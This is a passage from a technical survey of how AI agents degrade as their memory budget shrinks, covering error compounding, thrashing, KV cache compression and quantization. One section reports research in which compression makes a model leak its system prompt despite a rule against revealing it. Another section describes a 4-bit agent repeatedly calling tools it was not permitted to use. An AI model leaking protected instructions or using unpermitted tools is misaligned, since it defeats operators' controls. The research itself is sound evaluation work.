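The correlation between losses doesn't alone determine how much protection the copies provide. In an example from Anchan and Sen, each of many parallel answers has a 5.5% chance of being wrong, and the correlation between errors is 0.12. Under the common-shock model, a majority vote over many answers would still fail 0.7% of the time. Other patterns of dependence with the same correlation could raise that failure rate to as much as 3.1%.

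### Small errors over many steps

An episode gives an agent many chances to make a mistake, as the form with 20 fields did. If an episode has L steps, each step has an error rate ε, and any one error ruins the episode, then:

R_fail = 1 − (1 − ε)^L

Over 50 steps, error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% per step give episode failure rates of about 5%, 39% and 92%.

Long episodes reach the threshold earlier as the budget shrinks, but the steepness of the curve depends on how quickly the cuts multiply the step error rate. For failure to rise from 10% to 90%, that rate has to grow more than 20-fold, whether the episode has 50 steps or 500. This takes a cut of about 44 points in the cache if each 10-point cut doubles the rate, and about 13 points if each 10-point cut multiplies it by ten.

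The step error rate may also rise during an episode. Anchan and Sen illustrate this, using plausible but invented figures, with an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time while its context grows. Its error rate is about 1% in early steps, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Multiplying the chances of success over 50 transactions gives a 94% chance of at least one error, compared with 36% if every step were as reliable as the first.

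Their calculation assumes that steps fail independently once the context length and thinking budget are fixed. In practice, errors may cluster in certain episodes, in which case using the average step error rate overestimates how many episodes fail. Suppose the average is 1%, but four-fifths of episodes have no errors and the rest have an error rate of 5% per step. Then 18% of 50-step episodes fail, instead of the 39% expected if every step had a 1% error rate.

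The formula also assumes that a single error makes the episode fail, but many environments let an agent try again. The next table gives the failure rate for episodes of 50 tool calls, first with no errors allowed and then with the episode ending at the sixth failed call.

| Share of calls that fail | No allowance | Allowance of five failed calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 92% | 4% |
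| 10% | 99.5% | 38% |
| 15% | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 95% |

With the allowance, episode failure barely changes as the rate of failed calls rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%. After that it climbs quickly, going from 10% to 90% while the rate of failed calls grows about threefold. Without an allowance, the same climb takes a more than 20-fold increase. An allowance therefore makes an agent more reliable, but it also makes the collapse sharper and removes most of the early warning from the final score, which counting failed calls would restore.

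Real failures are less evenly spread. In the telecom tests of Gemma-4-31B at 4-bit precision, 46 of the 456 episodes used up the error allowance. If the same number of failed calls had been independent and equally likely in every episode, only about two episodes would have done so. Some tasks may have been harder, and errors may have led to more errors. Anchan and Sen cite research showing that mistakes already in a model's context make further mistakes more likely. Because of this clustering, the allowance starts to run out earlier than in the table, and failures rise more gradually.

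### When one loss causes another

The classic example of a loss that feeds on itself comes from computers in the 1960s. Several programs shared a small main memory, and pages of data that didn't fit stayed on a rotating drum or disk. A program that needed a missing page had to wait for it. Denning (1968), in *Thrashing*, called the pages that a program had used recently its *working set*. While all the working sets fit in memory, programs rarely had to wait. With too many programs, each one brought in pages by pushing out pages that another still needed, and the computer spent its time moving pages instead of computing.

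Denning defined a program's efficiency as the share of its time that it spent computing:

Efficiency = 1 ÷ (1 + m × T)

Here m is the chance that a reference is to a missing page, and T is the time needed to fetch the page, measured in memory references. T was about 10,000 for the fastest drums of the day. Efficiency was 91% if one reference in 100,000 was to a missing page, but only 9% if one in 1,000 was.

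Denning then imagined adding one more program to a memory that n identical programs filled exactly. If the new program takes its space equally from the others, m rises by 1/(n + 1). Going from nine programs to ten would raise m by 0.1, and efficiency would fall from 91% to about 0.1%. Denning called this a "complete collapse of service" and noted that intuition might suggest a gradual decline instead. The main cause is the long time needed to fetch a missing page. If T were 10 instead of 10,000, efficiency would still be about 50%. The calculation assumes that programs are as likely to need the displaced pages as any others, so a system that displaced the pages least likely to be needed would lose less efficiency.

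Denning later recalled that when engineers first met the problem, nobody knew how to calculate the threshold, and that it changed with the workload.

An agent's context can thrash too, with files in place of pages. An agent might consult seven equally long files in the same order, over and over, while its software deletes the oldest file whenever it needs space. With room for seven files, the agent reads each one once. With room for six, the software always deletes the file the agent will need next, so the agent has to reread a file at every consultation. Losing one file's worth of space raises the reread rate from 0% to 100%. A different deletion rule would avoid most of these rereads. If the software permanently kept five of the files and swapped the other two in and out, only two consultations in seven would need a reread.

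Rereading also has a tipping point. Suppose each deletion from the context leads to r rereads on average, and each reread leads to one further deletion. A single deletion then leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) deletions, counting itself, which is two if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the average total grows without limit. This assumes r is constant, but rereads fill the context and may force out other useful text, which would raise r.

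Mason saw such a loop while using Pichay, a program that replaces old file contents in a coding agent's context with a note on how to reread them. During one session of 681 turns, the program deleted content from the context 680 times, and the agent asked for deleted content 659 times. Three files totaling only 6,600 bytes kept leaving the context and returning, and while planning, the agent cycled through the same seven files. The shortage of context led to a shortage of API requests, and the session ended when it reached the provider's limit.

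This had not shown up when Mason replayed recorded sessions. Across 1,393,000 simulated deletions, the agent asked for deleted content only 354 times, or 0.0254% of the time. But the agent in a recorded session still had the files in its context, so it had little reason to request them again.

Agents that share a server can also push each other's data out of memory. While an agent waits for a tool, the server tries to keep the KV cache of its earlier turns, so that the model needs to process only the new text when the agent returns. *CONCUR* (2026) describes how paused agents lose their caches to active agents, then displace other agents' caches when they rebuild their own. Cache reuse can drop abruptly as a result. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the share of text the server could reuse fell from about 98% to 16–26% when this thrashing began.

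### Whether a collapsed agent recovers

If failures come only from unmet needs, lost copies or accumulated errors within an episode, restoring the budget should immediately bring the failure rate back down for new episodes, because each starts afresh. Feedback between episodes can keep the rate high even after the budget is restored. Engineers call a failure *metastable* if it persists after its original cause is gone, and *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

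Retries can create a feedback loop. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any request that goes unanswered for four steps. A queue of up to about 140 requests is harmless because the server can clear it in that time. If a surge makes the queue longer, clients start to send each request at least twice, and demand rises to 60 or more per step. The queue then keeps growing even after the surge ends and new requests return to 30. Agents that retry slow tool calls could create the same problem for the services they use.

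Valse and Jannesari (2026), in *Inside the Trap*, tested whether servers for agents can get stuck in this way. When an agent returned, the server had to process 551 tokens if the agent's cached text had survived and about 11,100 if it hadn't. They started with a load that the server handled well, then added a burst of 200 sessions within a minute. The burst acted like a temporary budget cut, since more sessions had to share the same cache. The server had to recompute lost text, which lengthened the queue, and the longer wait between an agent's turns gave other sessions more time to overwrite its cached text. In all 30 runs with a burst, the server was still reusing no cached text when the run ended 7,500 seconds later. Matching runs without a burst stayed healthy.

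Only the larger bursts had a lasting effect. In tests at one load, the server recovered from every burst of 25 or 40 sessions and from none of 60 or 100. It failed to recover from a burst of 50 in one run out of three.

Modest cuts in the load didn't free the server. To recover, the server has to receive work more slowly than it can process work without help from the cache. When Valse and Jannesari cut new sessions from 1.65 to 1.15 times that rate, all three runs stayed stuck. At 0.85 times, the backlog shrank, but the server was still stuck 6,300 seconds later. Capping the number of sessions in progress worked much better. It freed the server in all nine runs without turning any sessions away, though those that had to wait were delayed six to ten minutes on average. After they lifted the cap, the server stayed healthy at the same load as before. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) likewise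 finds that suspending work in progress is a more reliable remedy than refusing new work.

This dependence on past conditions is called *hysteresis*. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026) also finds it in simulations, where a collapsed server reuses little text under conditions in which a healthy one reuses a lot. A single curve R_fail(B) can't describe such a system, because the same budget can give two different results depending on what happened earlier. A test that restarts the server before testing each budget would find only the healthy result.

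These experiments measured how much work the server completed, not whether the agents made severe errors. Valse and Jannesari also used synthetic sessions that were never abandoned, and models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters. A slow server causes severe errors only if the delay has consequences, for example if an episode has a time limit or an agent mistakes a slow tool call for a failed one and repeats a payment.

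An agent's recovery in the middle of an episode depends on whether the lost information still exists somewhere. If it is in a file, the agent can read it again once there is enough room in its context. If compaction removed the only record of a customer's instruction, a larger context won't bring it back, and the agent may already have acted without it.

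## What a memory of a given size can preserve

A better compressor can avoid some losses, but no compressor can avoid all of them, because a small memory has too few possible states to represent every situation differently. Rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the least distortion that any method can achieve at a given rate. The *rate* is the number of bits stored per item, and the *distortion* is the average loss in reconstructing the items from those bits.

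A memory with room for only half a bit per flip cannot store a long record of fair coin flips without errors. Storing every other flip and guessing the rest gets 25% of the flips wrong. The best possible method, which encodes long stretches of flips together, gets about 11% wrong.

The theory also implies that as the budget shrinks, each bit removed raises the least possible average loss by at least as much as the one before. This is because a compressor can use one method on part of a record and another on the rest, so the least average loss at a middle budget never exceeds the straight line between the losses at a smaller and a larger budget. The invented agent S breaks this pattern, since its failure rate jumps from 4% to 62% as its cache shrinks from 40% to 30%, then levels off. At 30%, its operator could do better with the same total memory by giving three-quarters of the episodes a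 40% cache and rejecting the rest. Only 28% of episodes would then fail, even if every rejected episode counts as a failure.

*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) applies rate–distortion theory to prompts. In Shannon's version, the designer chooses both the compressor and the method of reconstruction, but someone shortening a prompt for an existing language model can choose only the compressor. The paper shows how to use a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, to calculate the least possible distortion for a fixed model. Some methods of shrinking the KV cache, including Spherical KV, also borrow from rate–distortion theory.

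### Memory that has to support a decision

An agent rarely has to reconstruct its history, but it does have to choose a good next action. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) therefore measures what a memory loses by the quality of the agent's decisions. In its model, the agent sees the current query and one of K memory states, and has no other access to its history. Each action has a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the history. If the best action for history h is worth μ*(h), and the agent takes an action a worth μ(h, a), the loss is:

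Δ(h, a) = μ*(h) − μ(h, a)

For a given query, a memory design sorts the possible histories into at most K groups and assigns one action to each group. The *decision rate–distortion frontier* is the smallest worst-case loss that any such design can achieve:

ε*(K) = minimum over designs of the maximum over histories of Δ(h, action for h's group)

According to the paper's *forgetting boundary*, histories can share a memory state with a loss of at most ε if and only if some single action has a loss of at most ε for all of them. This is because an agent that can't tell histories apart has to act the same way in all of them.

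Whether two histories can share a memory state depends on the actions they call for, not on how similar they look. Two airline conversations that differ only in fare class may need separate states if only one fare is refundable. Conversations about a canceled flight and a death in the family can share a state if both call for a full refund.

Many memory systems nevertheless group or retrieve text by similarity. The paper tested this approach on 1,000 pairs of questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. For each pair, it checked whether a model could answer both questions from one limited memory holding the evidence for both. The similarity of the underlying conversations hardly predicted the result (rank correlation 0.10).

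Checking histories in pairs isn't enough to design a memory. Suppose one customer would accept a refund or a voucher, another a voucher or a new flight, and a third a new flight or a refund. Any two of them have an acceptable action in common, but no action suits all three, so the agent needs two memory states.

Two numbers put limits on the frontier:

- The *covering number* at ε is the smallest number of groups in which every group has a shared action with a loss of at most ε. If K is at least this large, the worst-case loss can be ε or less.
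- The *packing number* at ε is the size of the largest set of histories in which no two can share a state with a loss of at most ε. If it exceeds K, two of those histories must share a state anyway, so the worst-case loss is above ε.

The paper states the packing bound with 2ε in place of ε, but its proof also works for the stronger version given here. For the three customers, the packing number is one and the covering number is two, so the packing bound alone does not show that one state is too few.

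Finding the best grouping is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check but nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Designing a memory with K states means choosing K actions so that at least one of them is good enough for each history. This is the *set cover* problem, a standard NP-complete problem. With 100 possible actions and ten states, there are about 17 trillion choices.

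The problem is this hard even if the designer knows the value of every action, and a real agent has to estimate those values. The paper's system, DeMem, approximates a solution by splitting a memory state when there is strong evidence that two histories in it need different actions. On LoCoMo conversations with annotated evidence, 85% of its splits were correct, but it missed 37% of the real conflicts.

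### Worst-case and average loss

Suppose an airline's agent handles four equally likely kinds of history, which call for a refund, a new flight, a voucher and a transfer to a human. Any wrong action incurs a loss of 1. With four memory states, the agent always acts correctly. With three, two kinds of history have to share a state, and the agent gets one of them wrong every time.

Suppose instead that the four kinds call for vouchers of $0, $50, $100 and $150. The loss is 0.1 for being off by one level, 0.4 for two levels, and 1 for three. The table gives the smallest possible losses in both cases.

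| Memory states | Four unrelated actions: worst case | Four unrelated actions: average | Four voucher sizes: worst case | Four voucher sizes: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.15 |

When the actions are unrelated, the worst-case loss jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the agent loses one state, while the average loss rises gradually, by 25 points for each state removed. The worst-case loss rises less sharply when near misses cause little loss, because the agent can merge neighboring voucher sizes and still be nearly right.

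R_fail(B) is an average over episodes. If a wrong action is a severe error, R_fail(B) follows the gradual column for unrelated actions. The worst-case loss shows an operator whether the agent now fails any kind of customer. The two measures differ most for rare cases. If one kind of history makes up 1% of episodes and the memory stops distinguishing it, the failure rate may rise by only one percentage point, even though the agent fails every customer of that kind. The synthetic experiments in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* report average loss, so they don't test the worst-case frontier directly.

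The shape of the failure curve also depends on the unit used to measure the budget. If an agent faces 1,024 equally likely kinds of history, each needing a different action, ten bits of memory are enough to tell them apart. Each memory state removed adds about 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, so the rate rises in a straight line. But removing one bit removes half the states, so the failure rate goes from 0% at ten bits to 50% at nine and 75% at eight.

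Pooling many records reduces this loss. If an agent stores thousands of such records together, with nine bits available per record, it can keep nine-tenths of them exactly and get about 10% wrong. The best possible code would get about 6.5% wrong. An agent that gives each record its own fixed nine-bit slot can't share bits between records, so it gets half of them wrong.

### Facts stored too coarsely

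A model can also give a wrong answer about a fact it has seen, if it didn't have room to store the fact precisely. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove a lower limit on such errors. They imagine N possible questions, each with one of A answers chosen at random. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions, stores what it can in B bits, and then has to answer a random question without looking anything up. Its error rate is at least:

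(M/N) × δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/A)

The second term covers questions whose answers the learner never saw, where it can only guess. The first covers facts that it saw but may have stored too coarsely. Here δ*(r) is the smallest possible error rate with r bits per fact. It is the error rate D at which:

r = log₂ A + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) − D log₂(A − 1)

With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact. The smallest possible error rate on facts the learner has seen is 1.1% at 3.2 bits, 27.5% at 1.6 bits, 53.1% at 0.64 bits and 90% at zero. The error rate rises smoothly as memory shrinks, and the first small cut raises it only slightly. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) proves a related theorem for memories used only to check whether an item belongs to a stored set.

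Wang and colleagues then taught real models invented facts, each linking a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They trained only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and varied its size through a setting called its rank. The table gives Qwen3-8B's error rates on facts from its training.

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 12% | 5% | 3% |
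| 8,192 | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 28,672 | 88% | 86% | 71% |

Larger adapters fail at higher numbers of facts, as the theory predicts, but their error rates rise more steeply than an ideal memory's would. The rank-64 adapter got 11% of 8,192 facts wrong and 71% of 28,672 facts wrong, whereas an ideal memory that started at 11% would have reached about 51%. The rank-16 adapter went from 38% to 86%, compared with about 65% for an ideal memory. This comparison assumes that an adapter's usable capacity stays fixed as the number of facts grows, which may not be true. Wang and colleagues use rank only as a stand-in for memory size and don't claim that models match the ideal curve.

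The error rate depends more on the number of independent facts than on the number of questions. When Wang and colleagues derived 8,192 questions from 820 underlying facts, the error rate was 9%, compared with 45% when every question had an independent answer.

How a memory allocates its bits can matter more than its average error. With 160 bits and 500 facts, a learner could store 48 facts exactly and guess the rest, getting 81% wrong. An ideal code that stores all 500 coarsely would get only 65% wrong. But an agent with 48 exact facts can keep a list of them and look up everything else, whereas the coarse code provides no such list of reliable answers. If a confident wrong answer is a severe error and looking things up takes little effort, the memory with the higher error rate may be the better choice.

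### Messages between agents

A message from one agent to another is also a compressed history. *Memory Is Communication* (2026) studies when an agent's stored history can replace a message from another agent without loss of performance. Performance can collapse sharply when messages are short, even if each one is only slightly less reliable than a longer one.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models agents arranged in a tree. The agents at the bottom vote on a yes-or-no question. Each agent above them reads the votes of the b agents directly below it, takes the majority and passes the result up. A message of m tokens has *fidelity* γ(m), which is 1 if the vote always arrives intact and 0 if the vote that arrives is as random as a coin toss. A fidelity of 0.6 means 20% of votes flip on the way. The agents' errors have correlation ρ.

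If the votes are only slightly better than chance, each layer multiplies their advantage over chance by:

α = γ(m) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × g)

Here g is the gain from an independent majority vote, which is 1.875 for five voters. If α is above 1, a deep tree strengthens a weak signal until it settles at a fixed level. If α is 1 or less, the signal fades with each layer and the final answer approaches a coin toss.

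For groups of five independent voters in a very deep tree, these formulas give a final accuracy of 99% if 10% of votes flip in transit, 85% if 20% flip, 70% if 22.5% flip, and 50% if 25% flip. Correlated errors can also reduce accuracy to 50%, even if the share of flipped votes stays the same. With 20% of votes flipped, this happens once the correlation exceeds about 0.24.

The threshold disappears if agents pass numerical estimates up the tree and each layer averages them instead of taking a majority vote. The squared error in a deep tree then settles at σ²/((b − 1)(1 − ρ)), where σ² is the variance of the noise that each message adds. Doubling that variance doubles the error at any noise level.

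Liu and colleagues checked the threshold only in simulations that follow their own assumptions. How sharp the threshold is when measured in tokens also depends on how quickly fidelity falls as messages get shorter. If halving a message raises the share of flipped votes only from 20% to 21%, even this steep transition will stretch over a wide range of message lengths.

### Why real memories do worse

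All these theorems limit what the best possible memory can preserve, and real memories can lose much more. Engineers have worked on image compression for decades, yet *The Gap Between Principle and Practice of Lossy Image Coding* (2025) estimates that an ideal method would need 35% less data than the reference software for the H.266 standard.

DeMem, which offers a rough comparison for agents, lost 8.6 points of accuracy on the annotated LoCoMo questions. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* estimates that a memory with the same number of states, grouped according to the annotated evidence, would lose at most 3.5 points. The paper attributes up to 4.7 more points to choosing the wrong memory state and up to 2.4 to missing details in the right one. These figures add up to more than the observed loss because their sum is an upper limit on it.

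A real agent's curve can differ in shape from the limit. Even when the limit declines smoothly, a compressor can collapse at a budget where much better performance is still possible. When the limit drops suddenly, a poor compressor may already have failed gradually at larger budgets, so its curve shows no visible jump at that point.

The decision frontier is also optimistic because it assumes the memory system receives the query before choosing a state. Context compaction usually happens before anyone knows what the agent will need. *KVMem* (2026) points out that if two histories produce the same summary, the agent can't later answer a question that depends on the difference between them. Suppose a history contains ten independent yes-or-no facts and the agent will need one of them. A memory system that receives the query first needs only two states, but one that compacts first needs 1,024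 to be sure of keeping the right fact, one for each combination of the ten facts.

Agents compact their histories repeatedly, so small losses can compound, just as errors compound over the steps of an episode. The formal model in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) covers only a single compaction.

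## Experiments that compress the model's cache or weights

Most experiments that reduce a real model's memory use compress either its KV cache or its weights, which share the same GPU memory. At 16-bit precision, Llama-3.1-8B's cache uses 131,072 bytes per token, so a 128,000-token conversation fills about 17 GB, slightly more than the 16 GB used by the model's eight billion weights.

The experiments that compress the cache mostly test how well models answer questions or follow instructions. The most detailed experiment that compresses weights tests agents that use tools, so it gives better evidence about how agents fail.

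### How to shrink a cache

For each new token, the model compares a query with the stored key of every earlier token. The better a key matches, the more its token's stored value contributes to the result. Several *attention heads* in each layer make these comparisons in parallel, and different heads can give more weight to different parts of the text.

*Eviction* deletes the keys and values of some tokens. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, while H2O keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. Some methods let each head keep a different set. *Quantization* stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the cache to a quarter of its size. Even 2 bits per number would leave 12.5% of the cache, so removing 90% requires eviction or another method.

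### A jump in hallucination near 90% compression

*Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on synthetic passages. Some passages were four-sentence biographies generated from a template. Others ran to about 1,100 words and linked several people or things, so a question might require following a chain of links. The experiments evicted between 10% and 90% of the cache, by default before the model received the question.

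Moderate compression did little harm on the simplest tasks. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 91 and 92 out of 100 on the biographies with a full cache, and stayed above 90 until about 40% of the cache was removed. Near 90% compression, the rate of hallucinated answers jumped in all five models.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues tested no compression level above 90%, where hallucination jumps, so their results can't show how narrow the transition is or whether hallucination levels off beyond it. They also report that hallucination rises fastest near 90%, but they would need measurements at higher compression to establish that the rate of increase peaks there.

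Performance sometimes declined before the sudden collapse. It declined earliest on questions that combined phrases from different parts of a passage, and it fell faster on chains of facts than on single facts. Even with a full cache, the same two models scored only 32 and 27 on the chains. On short passages, scores sometimes rose at intermediate compression, possibly because eviction removed distracting text.

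One of the tasks swapped the pronouns in some questions, so that the right answer was "I don't know". At 0% compression, Llama's score fell from 76 to 61 and Qwen's from 79 to 52 when the models received the questions before the compression step instead of after it. Nothing was evicted at that setting, so the drop can't be due to the cause the paper suggests, which is that eviction guided by the questions made the models commit too early. It must have another cause, such as the earlier position of the questions in the prompt. A tester who changes the prompt and the budget together could easily make the same mistake of blaming the smaller budget for a drop it didn't cause.

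### Erasure and rigidity

To explain the jump, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues track the tokens that contain the answer. A token counts as globally evicted only if no head retains it. At compression level α, the *Global Eviction Ratio* is:

GER(α) = (answer tokens that no head retains) ÷ (all answer tokens)

If an answer is four tokens long and one of them is missing from every head, GER is 25%. The model can no longer read that token from its cache, although it may still guess the token or may have already copied the information into another token's entry. The paper calls this kind of loss *erasure*.

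Heads that hold the same token act as spare copies, much like repeated facts in an agent's history. If eight heads retained tokens independently, the chance that all eight drop a given token would be 0.4% at 50% compression, 17% at 80%, 43% at 90% and 66% at 95%. The risk would therefore stay nearly flat for a long stretch and then rise steeply, but it wouldn't jump suddenly at exactly 90%. Real heads aren't independent, because the eviction method scores the same text for all of them and may rate the same token as useless in each.

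GER and hallucination rise together, which the paper takes as evidence that erasure is the main cause. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because more compression could raise both even if neither caused the other. A better test would compare questions at the same compression level, some whose answer tokens were erased and some whose answer tokens were kept.

Some answers were wrong even when GER was low. The paper attributes these errors to *rigidity*, in which the answer survives in the cache but the model fails to find it because too many heads focus on the same few tokens. It measures the variety in a layer as the number of different tokens that rank first for at least one head, divided by the number of heads. If 32 heads have eight different top-ranked tokens among them, the result is 0.25. Llama's heads overlapped most in the early layers and Qwen's in the late ones, so a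 method that compresses the same layers in every model could suit one family and harm the other.

The evidence for rigidity is less direct than for erasure, because Ananthanarayanan and colleagues did not test whether changing how much the heads agreed made the answers worse. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, which could still identify the type of answer, such as a person or a place, at compression levels where the models hallucinated. However, the internal states may still encode that the answer is a person after losing the person's name.

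None of these tests involved an agent. An agent might do better because it can reread a file when its cache no longer holds the contents, or worse because it needs many facts in one episode. If each step carried a 2% chance of losing a necessary fact, the loss would cause failure on 2% of single-step questions but 64% of 50-step episodes. An agent's performance could therefore collapse well before 90% compression.

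### Some instructions disappear before others

Operators usually put an agent's rules in its *system prompt*, the text that comes before every conversation. Because this text is reused so often, compressing its cache is an obvious way to save memory. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction methods on two models, Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The 541 test prompts contained instructions that a program can check, such as a requirement to answer in a certain language.

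As compression increased, the models stopped following some kinds of instruction much sooner than others. This is partly because some instructions are harder to follow, and differences appeared even when a prompt contained only one instruction. When a prompt contained several, the differences appeared at lower compression. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to eviction methods that delete more of one instruction than another.

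They demonstrated the danger with a two-part system prompt: a *defense* that told the model not to reveal its instructions, followed by a *directive* that told it how to answer. With most methods, the model soon began revealing its instructions to users who asked as compression increased, but it kept following the directive even at very high compression. It leaked the most with StreamingLLM and SnapKV, which kept much more of the directive than of the defense. When the defense came after the directive, performance on the directive fell quickly instead, though the effects of the two orders were not symmetrical.

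Leakage rose with compression, then fell at the highest levels because the model had lost the text it would have leaked. A tester who tried only light and extreme compression could miss the problem. The drop also contradicts the usual assumption that a failure rate only rises as the budget shrinks. If any failure to follow the directive also counted as a severe error, the rate would mostly rise with compression, since a model that has lost its instructions can't follow them.

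An airline's agent could fail in the same way if it lost the rule against refunding certain fares but still changed flights correctly. To catch this, the list of severe errors must include the forbidden refund, and the test tasks must include customers who ask for one.

Chen and colleagues propose two fixes that keep total compression the same. One protects chosen keywords from eviction, and the other evicts a similar share of each instruction. Both reduced leakage with little loss in following the directive. But evicting similar shares isn't enough if the method removes the wrong tokens. A method called K-Norm evicted the two instructions almost equally, but it removed the wrong tokens and performed badly on both.

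### Lowering precision before dropping text

A compressor can also keep a rough version of a token instead of deleting it. Keys need more precision than values because the model exponentiates the score for how well a query matches a key. An error that raises this score by 1 multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. An error in a value only shifts the result in proportion to the token's weight.

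Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression*, use this difference in a method called VECTOR. For some tokens, it keeps the exact key, discards the value, and later estimates the value from the key with a linear formula. At 90% compression, ordinary eviction keeps 10% of tokens in full. VECTOR uses the same memory to keep about 5% in full and only the keys of another 10%. At this compression level, SnapKV with VECTOR outperformed six competing methods on all three models tested.

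The middle option helps only if the estimates are good enough. Suppose w* is the importance of the tokens on the borderline of eviction, and w̄ is the average importance of the tokens that the method would keep at least in part. If importance and estimation error are unrelated, Lin and colleagues show that a small move toward estimation reduces the total loss when:

R² > w̄ ÷ (w* + w̄)

R² is the share of the variation in values that the formula explains. If borderline tokens are as important as the average, R² has to exceed 0.5 for estimation to be worth the memory it uses. If they are a tenth as important, it has to exceed 0.91, so the memory is better used for exact copies of the important tokens. The formula's average R² was between 0.69 and 0.94 on five models, which suggests that estimation helps most when the budget is so tight that eviction has to remove important text. The tests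 used long documents and conversations, not agents.

Spherical KV, the method of Chauhan and colleagues, extends the idea to several levels of precision. It stores each key as a length and a compact code for its direction. The score for a query q and a key k is:

Score = (length of q × length of k × cos θ) ÷ √d

Here θ is the angle between the two and d is the number of dimensions. The method estimates cos θ from the codes without rebuilding the full key. A controller then chooses which entries to keep and how precisely to store each one, within a fixed number of bytes. It favors the choices that prevent the most damage per byte and lowers an entry's precision before dropping it.

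The controller always keeps retrieved evidence, recent instructions, safety-critical text and unusually large keys at the highest precision. It also estimates how far rounding could shift the scores behind the current decision. If the shift could exceed the gap between the scores of the two best options, the controller raises the precision of the entries involved. It lowers the precision again only after the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold, to avoid switching back and forth.

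This design could plausibly turn a sudden collapse into a gradual decline, because dropping the wrong entry can remove a booking reference completely, while lower precision spreads small errors over many entries. It can't prevent every collapse, because once all unprotected entries are at the lowest precision, further cuts have to drop some of them. If the protected entries alone need 15% of the cache, a controller with a 10% budget can't protect them all. Chauhan and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimate of an entry's importance may be right on average and still miss the entry that matters.

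They claim smoother degradation but report no measured failure curve, including for agents. They ran tasks from two collections of agent tests, AgentBench and ToolBench, but their results tables give one quality score for each model and context length, without separating the agent tasks from the other workloads.

The 24–42% cut in cache memory reported in the abstract is also too small to test for a collapse near 90%. Even the memory figures are doubtful. For Llama-3.1-8B with a context of 128,000 tokens, one table reports a cut of 65% and another a cut of 34.5%, although both are supposed to describe the operating point chosen by the same rule. Both tables also put the uncompressed cache at under 2,400 bytes per token, less than a fiftieth of the 131,072 bytes implied by the model's dimensions.

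### Fewer bits per weight

Quantizing the weights slightly changes every calculation the model makes, but removes no text. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* uses τ²-bench, in which an agent resolves a request from a simulated customer, to measure the effect on agents. The two domains, retail and telecom, have 114 tasks each. Running every task four times gave 456 episodes for each combination of model, domain and precision. An episode ended when the customer closed the conversation, when ten tool calls had failed, or after 300 steps. The simulated customer always ran on the same 16-bit model, so only the agent's precision changed.

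Four models ran in both domains and two more only in telecom, which makes ten combinations of model and domain. The most common error in telecom was calling a tool that wasn't on the agent's list.

| Model (telecom) | Out-of-list calls, 16-bit | Out-of-list calls, 8-bit | Out-of-list calls, 4-bit | Tasks solved, 16-bit | Tasks solved, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 19.5% | 17.0% | 38.3% | 66.7% | 65.4% |
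| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 19.3% | 19.1% | 23.1% | 54.2% | 50.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 91.6% | 95.2% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 98.2% | 96.3% |

At 4 bits, the share of out-of-list calls rose significantly only in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the ten combinations showed a significant change in solved tasks. Rerunning one set of 456 episodes unchanged moved the score by about 1.5 points, more than the drop for Gemma-4-31B.

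The paper places the cliff between 8 and 4 bits, but it tested nothing in between. Even if the model's errors rose steadily with the size of the rounding error, they could still look like a cliff when plotted against bits. With evenly spaced levels, removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding error, so going from 8 bits to 4 makes it about 16 times larger.

Nearly all of Gemma-4-31B's out-of-list calls were to real tools that only the customer could run. In one episode, where a customer couldn't send picture messages from his phone, the 4-bit agent tried four times to run one of these tools, a messaging test. It then correctly worked out that the phone was on a slow network and had him change the setting. When that didn't fully solve the problem, it tried six times to check another setting on his phone, which used up its allowance of ten failed calls, and it scored zero. On the same task,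 the 16-bit agent reached the same diagnosis but asked the customer to run the tools, and it succeeded.

### Why the score stayed flat

Gemma-4-31B seems to have got worse in telecom under some definitions of failure but not others. The last row of this table is a projection from the logs.

| What counts as a failed episode | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Task not solved | 33.3% | 34.6% |
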